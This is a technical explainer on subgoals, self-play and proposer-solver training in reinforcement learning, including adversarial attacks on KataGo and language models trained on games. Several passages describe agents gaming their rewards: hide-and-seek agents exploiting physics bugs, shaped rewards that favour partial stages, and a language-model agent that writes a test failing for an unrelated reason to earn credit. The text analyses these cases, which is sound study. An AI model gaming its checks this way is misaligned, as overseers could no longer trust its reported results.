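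The lock example shows why the tests are necessary. Let H be 5, and ignore discounting. Four subgoals of five choices each earn the higher level −1, −1, −1 and 0, a total of −3. Setting the open lock as the first subgoal would earn 0 if it worked. The lower level can't make 20 choices in 5 actions, so this subgoal never appears among the hindsight actions. Without tests, nothing would correct the network if it happened to value the subgoal at 0, and the higher level would keep choosing it. A failed test gives the subgoal a value of −5, which is worse than the −3 for the feasible plan. A value of −H is worse than that of any successful plan, because a plan can contain at most H subgoals and the last one earns 0.

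Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and on simulated pendulum, arm and ant tasks. In every task, three levels did better than two, and two did better than a single policy with hindsight relabeling. The two-level agent also beat HIRO on the three tasks where they compared the two methods. Removing the tests worsened performance, as did penalising every missed subgoal, including misses that exploration noise could have caused. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) also found all three techniques effective.

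HIRO's designers had less success with relabeling. When they relabeled the lower level's experience with random goals, learning sped up at first but soon levelled off. They suspect this happened because the lower level had to learn to satisfy almost any goal, including many the higher level would never set. Relabeling could also help more in Levy and colleagues' tasks because the rewards there were sparse.

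The penalty also changes the higher level's reward. It is the same whether the lower level misses a subgoal by a centimetre or a metre, so the higher level may choose an easy subgoal when a near miss on a harder one would have been better for the task.

Hindsight actions can also bring back hindsight bias. When the robot gets stuck on the loose gravel, the agent records a successful request for that spot, so it records failures to reach the far side only when it is testing the subgoal. If the agent tests 30% of its subgoals, 100 tries produce 25 successful records and about 22 penalties, so the apparent success rate is 53% instead of 25%. The penalty may still be large enough to deter the agent from the risky route, but that depends on H, which the designer chose for other reasons.

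To check for unreachable subgoals, designers can measure how often the lower level reaches its subgoals with exploration noise turned off. If the rate stays low, the subgoals are too far away or the lower level isn't learning. If the rate is high but the task's success rate remains at 0, the subgoals are easy to reach but don't help complete the task.

### Where the benefit comes from

In principle, an agent that can observe everything relevant doesn't need a hierarchy, because a single policy that decides at every step can be optimal. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) investigated why hierarchies did so much better in practice, using four tasks in which an ant had to find its way through a maze or push blocks. Single policies made almost no progress on any of them.

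One possible explanation is that longer actions make learning easier by shortening the task the higher level faces. The researchers tested this by separately varying how many steps each request lasts while the agent gathers experience and how many steps each record covers when the higher level learns. HIRO normally sets both to 10. For learning, it mattered only that each record covered more than one step. Longer requests while gathering experience helped on three of the four tasks, but even single-step requests allowed some progress.

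They then trained a single policy alongside the hierarchy, drawing 30% of its training data from the hierarchy's experience and the rest from its own. With updates that added up rewards over three steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchy on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. The same kind of policy failed when it trained only on its own experience, so the hierarchy helped mainly by finding useful experience to learn from.

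If so, better exploration should be enough without a hierarchy. The researchers tried two ways of providing it:

- *Explore & Exploit* trains one policy on the task's reward and another to reach random goals. Every few steps, the agent randomly chooses which one to follow, with an 80% chance of the task policy. Both learn from all the experience.

- *Switching Ensemble* trains five policies on the task's reward and switches between them at random.

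Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchies on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short when the ant had to clear a block from its path. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploring in a consistent way for several steps at a time. Using separate networks for separate policies also helped, both with and without a hierarchy.

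Using a separate policy for exploration can keep the added reward out of the final policy's training. In Explore & Exploit, only the exploring policy earns reward for reaching goals. The task policy trains on the task's reward throughout, and the designers can discard the explorer at the end. In a hierarchy, by contrast, the lower level still controls the robot after training and keeps any habits it learned from the subgoal reward.

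The study covered four related tasks and hierarchies with requests of fixed length. Nachum and colleagues didn't test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills to new tasks, and they note that tasks with sparser rewards may need other ways of exploring. In the lock, an extreme case of sparse reward, five policies would have no reward to learn from, so they would all keep guessing, and switching between them wouldn't open it any sooner.

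### Reaching a subgoal in the wrong way

In HIRO's block-pushing task, a simulated ant must reach a target straight ahead, behind a movable block. If the ant walks straight towards the target, it pushes the block along until it seals off the path, so it has to go round to the left and push the block aside first. If the higher level sets a subgoal slightly further forward, the lower level can reach it and receive its full reward while making the task impossible. HIRO usually learned to take the detour, since the higher level was trained on the task's reward and could set subgoals along a different route.

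The higher level can't correct some mistakes by choosing a different subgoal. Suppose it can specify where a robot's hand should be but not how the hand should hold a mug. The lower level might always grip the mug over the rim because that is quickest, and the robot then can't pour water into it.

Designers can look for such failures by comparing the success rate of the whole task with those of its parts. If the robot achieves each of four subgoals 90% of the time from starting states that the designers chose, it should complete all four about 66% of the time. If it completes all four only 30% of the time, it probably finishes some stages in states from which the next stage is harder. Designers can make the subgoal more specific, for example by including the grip, or train each stage from the states in which the previous one actually ends. The second remedy doesn't help when those states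 make the rest of the task impossible.

### Subgoals for language-model agents

A language-model agent that fixes bugs in a large program may take hundreds of steps before a final test shows whether it succeeded. Either the developers or the model can split the task into subgoals written as instructions, such as to reproduce the bug, find its cause, change the code and pass the tests.

Giving the model a list of subgoals as instructions does not change the reward. The model may succeed more often because it works in a better order, which helps exploration. Rewarding each completed subgoal uses the same list but changes the reward.

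Rewarding subgoals lets a model learn from tasks it rarely completes. If an agent gets through each of four stages 30% of the time, it completes the task in only 0.8% of attempts. In GRPO, about 94% of groups of 8 attempts would then contain no success, and the model would learn nothing from them. If a verifier also marks the first stage, about 94% of groups would contain both a pass and a failure on that stage, which the model can learn from.

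But rewarding intermediate stages can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agent earns 0.2 for each of three intermediate stages and 1 for passing the final tests. One strategy completes all the intermediate stages every time but fixes the fault in only 10% of attempts, for an average reward of 0.7. Another skips those stages and fixes the fault half the time, for an average of 0.5. Training reinforces the first, although it succeeds a fifth as often. The verifiers can also be wrong. If the agent gets credit for reproducing a fault whenever a new test fails, it can write a test that fails for an unrelated reason.

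Taking the bonuses back after a failed attempt, as potential-based shaping would, doesn't help GRPO, because all failed attempts would again total 0. A smaller bonus works better. At 0.05 per stage, the two ways of working average 0.25 and 0.5, so training favours the one that fixes more faults. In a group where every attempt fails, the model can still learn from those that got further. Developers should record the success rate on the final tests separately, because even with the smaller bonus, the average reward can rise to 0.15 without the agent fixing any faults.

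## Competitive self-play in games

In a game, the difficulty of winning depends on the opponent. *Competitive self-play* trains an agent against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent starts out as weak as the agent and improves along with it.

Suppose two copies of an agent each make one attempt at the 20-choice lock, and the copy that gets further wins. If both guess at random, two games in three have a winner. The agent therefore has something to learn from in its first few games, although either copy would open the lock only about once in a million attempts.

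Without draws, equally skilled players each win half their games, whether they are beginners or experts. The learnability score is highest at this success rate, so a reward for winning stays informative as the agent gets better. Against a fixed opponent, the agent may lose every game at first and win nearly every game later, and it learns little at either extreme.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a language model on simple games through self-play. Its win rate against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier was 52% early in training and 51% near the end. When the same model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, it won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5% at step 384.

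Playing against an equal opponent doesn't help if beginners can't finish a game. Self-play suits Go partly because even a game between two terrible players has a winner. In the lock race, almost every early game would be a draw if a copy had to open the lock to win. Declaring the copy that gets further the winner avoids this, but it requires a measure of partial progress, which designers could also have used for shaping.

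### The training loop

1. Pick an opponent, either the current policy or a saved copy of an earlier one.

2. Play the game to the end. The usual reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

3. Update the current policy from its own moves. If it played both sides, use the moves of both.

4. Save a copy of the policy from time to time and add it to the pool of opponents.

5. Test the policy against opponents that it doesn't train against. Its win rate against itself stays near 50% whether or not it is improving.

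If the two sides have different jobs, such as taking a penalty kick and saving it, designers can train a separate policy for each side or give a single policy its side as an input.

The choice of opponent in step 1 makes a large difference. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested this on simulated wrestlers that tried to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. Some wrestlers were humanoids, and others were four-legged robots called ants. There were four versions of each. Each version trained on opponents drawn evenly from a different part of the training history, then wrestled the other three. The table gives each version's average win rate in those matches. The win rates don't average 50% because some matches were draws.

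| Opponents in training | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent 20% of copies | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All copies | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest copy gave the worst results for both the ant and the humanoid. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the oldest copies helped the ants because even an ant that moves at random is a reasonable opponent in a small ring. An untrained humanoid falls over, so a humanoid learns nothing from beating it.

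OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2, used a mixture. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its games against the latest version and 20% against past ones. Each of the N past versions had a quality score q_i, and versions with higher scores came up more often. When the current agent beat version i, the score changed to

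q_i ← q_i − η/(N p_i)

where p_i was the probability of picking that version and η was 0.01. Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that some versions rarely get a chance to lose. Versions that the agent beats easily soon drop out of use, while those that still give it trouble remain.

The best opponent may also depend on the environment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that picks an opponent and an environment as a pair.

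### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest copy. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first, so wins against the previous version don't reliably measure overall progress.

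If each version learns to beat the average of all the earlier ones, and switches to a new move whenever two are equally good, the versions play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times, and so on. After 12 versions, the counts are 4 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors. A player who picks one of these 12 versions at random for each game is hard to beat. On average, the best reply wins only one more game than it loses in every 12, and this margin shrinks towards zero as the number of versions grows.

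In rock-paper-scissors, the twelfth version of the agent always plays paper, so scissors beats it every time. The average of the versions is safe from this, but the last version alone is not. Designers can keep all the versions and pick one at random, or train a separate network to imitate the average.

Most games aren't as circular as this, but the problem does occur in practice. OpenAI Five trained partly against its past versions to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent that needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its predecessor forgets how to play against anything else. Bansal and colleagues saw win rates oscillate in long runs as agents adapted to their particular opponents. Training three policies together, with each facing past and present versions of all three, produced much better humanoid wrestlers than training each policy alone. The ants did about equally well either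 way, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants.

A *league* adds *exploiters*, agents trained only to beat the main agent. Suppose the main agent plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each. An exploiter that always plays paper wins 40% of its games and loses 30%. Playing against it trains the main agent to play rock less, even though always playing paper would do badly against most other opponents.

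Training exploiters takes a lot of compute because each one needs its own training run. They are most useful once the main agent regularly beats all its saved copies, because games against those copies no longer reveal its weaknesses.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. At an *equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy averages at least a fixed result, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to pick each move at random with equal probability. This strategy breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who knows it. It also only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, because an equilibrium strategy limits losses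 but doesn't necessarily take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this guarantee. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the amount the best possible opponent can earn above the value of the game. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the mixture of 12 versions has 1/12, and choosing evenly has 0. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium. However, a neural network trained on a limited number of games may end up far from one.

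With three players, even an exact equilibrium strategy may not protect a player if the other two collude. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. When all three choose at random, everyone averages 0 and nobody can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players agree to make the same random choice each round, the third differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 per round, no matter how the third plays.

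Self-play has a different problem in games where both players can gain, because agents may learn a convention that agents from other training runs don't share. Two cars that meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, so each convention is an equilibrium. Copies trained together may settle on the left and never crash into each other, but they will crash into a car from another run that settled on the right, although both cars are playing equilibrium strategies.

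Small changes to the reward can also remove the guarantee. Bansal and colleagues gave both wrestlers −1,000 for a draw, the same as for a loss. This penalty pushes the wrestlers to finish the match, but the game is no longer zero-sum.

### From backgammon to StarCraft

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1995, learned backgammon by playing against itself. After 1.5 million games, it lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The dice probably helped it learn, since they took it into positions it wouldn't have chosen.

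AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go from random play with a reward only for winning. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of the game, which let it search through possible continuations before each move.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Its agents first learned to imitate human games, so they didn't need a long search to find a sensible first strategy. They then trained in a league with exploiters.

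### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) studied what agents can learn from competition without any reward for individual skills. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. An agent could lock an object in place so that the other team couldn't move it. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any reward. At each step after that, the hiders got 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite.

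Six strategies appeared in turn:

1. The seekers chased the hiders, and the hiders ran away.

2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.

3. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and jumped in.

4. Ten million games later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building their shelter.

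5. After about 380 million games in all, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto it and rode it to the shelter.

6. The hiders locked all the boxes before building.

"Box surfing" emerged after the fourth strategy, which Baker and colleagues had expected to be the last. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent could stand on a box, hold on to it, and move it. Agents also exploited other errors in the physics, and some hiders left the area behind a shield of boxes.

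The reward was the same throughout, so competition led the agents to use the physics engine in ways nobody had intended. Competition also gave the hiders a reason to counter the surfing. But some tricks may have no counter, and then the designers have to step in. For example, Baker and colleagues gave a 10-point penalty to any agent that went too far outside the play area.

Reaching the fourth strategy with the standard settings took 132 million games and 34 hours, and runs with much smaller batches of experience never reached it. Fewer strategies appeared when there was less random variation between games.

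The skills learned in hide-and-seek did not carry over easily to other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained with a reward for novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks. On the fourth, which tested whether they could keep count of hidden boxes, they did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents. On the fifth, building a shelter around an object, they learned more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, although they had built shelters in millions of games.

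Bansal and colleagues got a better result with a simpler skill. They exposed a humanoid wrestler to simulated wind, which it had never encountered, and counted the steps until it fell or left the ring. In the weakest wind, the wrestler averaged 372 steps, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

### Shaped rewards within self-play

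A humanoid that can't stand up is unlikely to win a wrestling match on purpose, and Bansal and colleagues' agents learned nothing useful from the competition reward alone. So they began with a shaped reward and phased it out. The reward at step t was

r_t = α_t s_t + (1 − α_t) R, with R counted only at the end of the match

where s_t is the shaping reward, R is the reward for the result, and α_t falls steadily from 1 to 0. For wrestlers, s_t paid for staying upright and charged for effort and for distance from the centre of the ring. The shaping lasted for about 10% to 15% of training.

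Other agents kept the shaping reward throughout training. The wrestlers learned to stand up and move to the centre of the ring. In a penalty shoot-out, the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, and the goalkeeper learned to stand but not to defend. Agents whose shaping reward had faded out clearly beat those that kept it. Competition therefore didn't correct the behaviour that the shaping reward encouraged while agents could still earn that reward.

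In the shoot-out, though, the reward depended on more than the result. Goalkeepers who made a save earned a permanent bonus of 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because Bansal and colleagues found this made the saves look more realistic.

OpenAI Five used shaping without phasing it out. Its players earned reward for winning, but also for steps such as gaining gold and destroying buildings. Two teams could have exploited such a reward by leaving each other alone to gather gold. The designers prevented this by subtracting the other team's average reward, so a team benefited from gold only if it collected more than its opponents. The system beat the reigning world champions in 2019, so its shaped reward was evidently aligned well enough with winning. Because the system used shaping throughout, its success is weak evidence that self-play can replace shaping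 in such a long game.

### Losing to a player that amateurs can beat

Self-play trains an agent against opponents that play like itself, which can leave it badly prepared for others. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this by training new opponents against humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had already trained through self-play. The new opponents didn't become good at the game, but they often won by moving in strange ways that disrupted the humanoids' play. The humanoids weren't very good either, so a stronger agent might not have lost this way.

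Wang and colleagues tested that possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play. They trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. A new attacker would lose every game to the full program, so they used a curriculum in which the attacker first played an early version of KataGo. When its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to later versions and to versions that searched more positions.

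The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Whether this counts as a real weakness depends partly on the scoring rules, so Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker.

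The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search ahead. It won about 96% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to play much better than any human. Against an undefended KataGo that searched 10 million positions, it still won 72%. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used for KataGo.

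Amateurs can beat this attacker, although it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The wins therefore form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though KataGo is superhuman. Experts can also learn the attacker's strategy and use it against KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but its own copies presumably never used this strategy.

### Trying to repair KataGo

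Beating an already known attacker is fairly easy. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each.

For the first, KataGo's developers had started a small share of its self-play games from positions with these rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The networks trained this way defended well against the original attacker. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer should have been safe if convolutional networks were the cause of the weakness.

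| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | New trick with two sacrificed stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
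| Transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research by the institute FAR.AI, reports that an attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 positions but only 27% at 65,536. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. Amateurs can understand it and learn to avoid it, while KataGo seems to have learned particular examples without the general idea.

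Training an attacker often took much less computing than training the program it attacked. The attacker with the sacrificed stones used 6% as much computing as its victim, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. But within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could practise against. A league with exploiters would have the same computing demands.

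Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. An agent that faces only opponents with its own strength and approach to the game may never explore the positions that would correct its mistakes. They suggest training a varied population of agents or aiming directly for an equilibrium, but tested neither. Their experiments don't rule out a general fault in deep learning, or the possibility that a much deeper transformer would do better.

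Later work hasn't settled the question. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed the attacks on KataGo among the known flaws of programs of this kind. KataGo has since adopted transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights in its announcement, *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. This evidence is about ordinary games, at which KataGo was already superhuman when the attackers beat it.

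*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an attacker that can take away some of an agent's moves. It tested agents trained by self-play, mostly on small poker games, and all of them were vulnerable, including those trained with a method that learns an average over past strategies. Choosing which moves to remove gave the attacker a 2.2-fold advantage over removing them at random in a game with 50 states, and a 4.8-fold advantage in a game with 5,531. More training didn't help the agents recover. Averaging over past opponents prepares an agent for what those opponents could do, and no opponent in a normal game can remove an agent's moves.

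### Language models that learn from games

Developers usually train language models to win games in the hope that the models will get better at reasoning in general. A game provides a reliable verifier and endless practice without any written problems.

In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of three simple games: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker called Kuhn poker, and a trading game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move. Each side receives a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

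The two sides of a game often have unequal chances of winning. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the first player wins 70% of games with no draws, the average result is 0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. Liu and colleagues keep a running average for each side of each game and subtract it from the result. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. Its text shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its general reasoning scores fell from 44% to 40%.

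Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training models to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games. They tested five models on eight sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, and the table gives the average scores in percent.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
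| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three models, base models with little or no training in following instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already had such training or learned from a reasoning model, gained 2 points or less. Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model to 43.4, almost as high as all three games together did. A game with three cards can't teach much mathematics, so self-play probably helped base models mainly to use abilities they already had, such as working through a problem case by case.

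Liu and colleagues had another language model label such habits in the written reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the mathematics solutions. This fits the idea that some habits carry over, but it doesn't show that they caused the higher scores.

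In a replication, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026, *Stratagem*) ran SPIRAL's own code on the smallest Qwen model. Its score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50% before training to 45% after, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. A difference of 5 points is only two answers, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning can't distinguish reasoning that works elsewhere from tricks that work only in one game. They therefore bring back a form of shaping. GPT-4 grades the reasoning in a sample of the games, and the rest receive the average grade of their batch. The training signal becomes

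A′ = Aφ + 0.2ψ

where A is the result minus its running average, φ grades how general the reasoning is, from 0 to 1, and ψ grades how well it develops during the game, from −1 to 1. Their model scored 60% on AMC-23, and 20% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, compared with 10% for the base model.

The first grade is applied as a multiplier, φ, which makes both wins and losses count for more when the model uses general reasoning. If general reasoning wins no more often than game-specific tricks, the two effects cancel and the multiplier does not favor general reasoning. The second grade is added to the reward, so the model can earn it by writing text that GPT-4 rates highly, even in a game it loses.

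*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create new games. One model writes a description of a game, and another writes the code inside a template that fixes how the game assigns rewards. A third model then codes the game again from the description alone, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different winners. This catches programs that run without errors but implement a different game from the one described. The system produced 26 new games and 336 variants with different rules, board sizes or notation.

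With so many variants, each comes up too rarely for a reliable running average. The system therefore combines the average of the other results for the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. In the main runs, the two have equal weight when a game comes up five times in a batch. For example, if the other four results average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the expected result is 0.3.

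Qwen3-4B-Base first learned from games that a larger model had played against itself, which raised its average score on 13 sets of questions from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. Imitating the same larger model on reasoning problems unrelated to games gave 60.8%, and using only SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, both about 2 points lower than with the new games.

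## Self-play in which one agent sets tasks for another

Many tasks, such as stacking blocks or proving theorems, have no opponent. Self-play can still provide practice at the right difficulty if one agent, the proposer, sets tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. The designers don't have to write or rank the tasks, but they must choose how to reward the proposer, and a bad choice can fill training with useless tasks.

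### Setting a task by acting it out

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017), the proposer sets each task by doing it. It acts from a starting state and then stops. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets and the solver must reach the state where the proposer stopped. In the "reverse" version, the solver takes over from that state and must return to the start. In the 20-choice lock, a proposer that stops after four correct choices has set the task of making four correct choices.

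If the proposer takes t_P steps and the solver takes t_S, their rewards, apart from a scaling constant, are

solver: −t_S

proposer: max(0, t_S − t_P)

The two turns together can last at most T steps. If the solver fails, t_S counts as T − t_P, so the proposer earns max(0, T − 2t_P).

Suppose T is 80, and the solver can repeat any task of up to 10 steps as fast as the proposer but fails at anything longer. A 5-step task earns the proposer nothing, because the solver also takes 5 steps. An 11-step task earns 80 − 22 = 58, a 20-step task earns 40, and a 40-step task earns nothing. The proposer therefore does best with the shortest task that the solver can't do. Once the solver has learned the 11-step task, that task earns the proposer nothing, and the best choice is a 12-step task.

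By acting out the task, the proposer also shows that it is possible, whereas PAIRED needs a second agent to show that a maze has a solution. In the repeat version, the solver could succeed by copying the proposer's actions, provided the environment is deterministic. In the reverse version, the task may be impossible if some moves can't be undone. In a random environment, the proposer may succeed by chance. For example, tossing a coin and getting heads doesn't show that the solver can get heads at will.

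Sukhbaatar and colleagues also worked out that if training reached an equilibrium, the solver would have learned the shortest route between every pair of states. They assume a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a separate table entry for every pair of current and target states, starting points that cover the whole environment, and either resets or fully reversible moves. At equilibrium, the proposer's reward must be 0, because if a task gave the proposer a positive reward, the solver could improve by taking the shortest route. The solver must also be fast on tasks that the proposer never sets. If it were slow on one of them, the proposer could get a positive reward by setting that task and taking the shortest route itself, so training wouldn't be at an equilibrium.

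In practice, training changes policies in small steps, so the proposer may never discover tasks it isn't already setting. Its reward also doesn't encourage it to vary its tasks, since repeating the hardest one earns just as much. In an experiment with a simulated swimming worm, the proposer came to favor one direction, so the solver mostly learned to swim that way. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggest training several proposers to behave differently from one another.

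In most of the experiments, the solver alternated between these tasks and a target task with its own reward. In one target task, set in a grid world, the agent had to turn on a light and use a key to reach a flag behind a locked door. The proposer changed one object per task at first, then two, then three, whereas a proposer that acted at random never changed more than one. The solver learned to reach the flag much sooner than an agent trained without self-play.

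Self-play helped more when it more closely resembled the target task, in which the light always started off. When the light usually started on in self-play, the repeat version did poorly because the solver rarely had to turn it on. The reverse version still worked well because the proposer often turned the light off and the solver had to turn it back on.

The worm earned reward on its target task, eating apples and avoiding bombs, sooner than agents trained with two leading exploration methods, but its final reward was about the same. This comparison counts only steps on the target task. In one version, three-quarters of all steps were self-play, so self-play may not have reduced the total amount of practice.

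### Arranging objects on a table

In *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used the repeat version to train a simulated robot arm. The proposer moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps, and the solver has to recreate the result from the same starting arrangement. The proposer gets a reward of 5 if the solver fails and 0 if the solver succeeds. It also gets 1 for a valid goal, meaning it moved something and knocked nothing off the table, and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the permitted area.

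The solver earns 1 for each object it puts in place, loses 1 if it moves that object away again, and earns 5 when everything is in place. With several objects, this scheme rewards partial progress in a form close to potential-based shaping, although Plappert and colleagues call the reward sparse.

The proposer gets the same reward for a goal far beyond the solver's ability as for one just beyond it, so the reward alone doesn't keep the tasks at a useful level. Plappert and colleagues also used the proposer's actions as demonstrations for the solver, but only for goals the solver had failed to reach, to avoid teaching it clumsy routes.

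They tested the solver on tasks it had never practised: pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks. It learned all of them. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on these tasks. An agent trained without a curriculum made no progress. An agent whose goals gradually moved further away learned only to push and flip a single block, and an agent trained with all their hand-made curricula combined still didn't learn to lift or stack.

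The demonstrations were essential, because a solver that didn't imitate the proposer failed every test task. The agents with hand-made curricula had no proposer to imitate, so the comparison shows that tasks and demonstrations together worked where a curriculum alone did not, but it doesn't show that the proposer chose better tasks.

In a larger experiment with up to ten objects of many shapes, one policy learned to do some new tasks, such as setting a table, but had trouble catching a rolling ball and stacking more than three blocks in order. All the experiments ran in simulation because the solver has to start from exactly the same arrangement as the proposer.

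### Language models that write their own problems

A language model can write down a task instead of acting it out. This removes the need for resets, but a written problem may have no solution, or no single right answer, so most systems rely on a verifier. Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, uses programs as tasks. According to *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026), one model sets and solves the tasks under different instructions, and the solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples.

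1. The proposer writes a program and an input.

2. The verifier runs the program to find the correct output.

3. The solver predicts the output several times, and the verifier marks each prediction. Let s be the share that are correct.

4. The solver earns 1 for each correct prediction. The proposer earns 1 − s if s is above 0, and nothing if s is 0.

5. Training updates both roles.

R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models, both from 2025, also work without a collection of human-written problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the methods that reward the proposer only according to the solver's success rate.

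The reward 1 − s appears to favour the hardest task that the solver can do at all, but the number of attempts sets a limit. If the solver's true success rate is p and it makes k attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^k

The second term removes the reward of 1 that a task would otherwise earn when every attempt fails. With 8 attempts, the average reward is highest at a success rate of about 26%. The peak falls to 17% with 16 attempts and to about 6% with 64. Increasing the number of attempts to measure s more accurately therefore also makes the proposer's ideal task harder.

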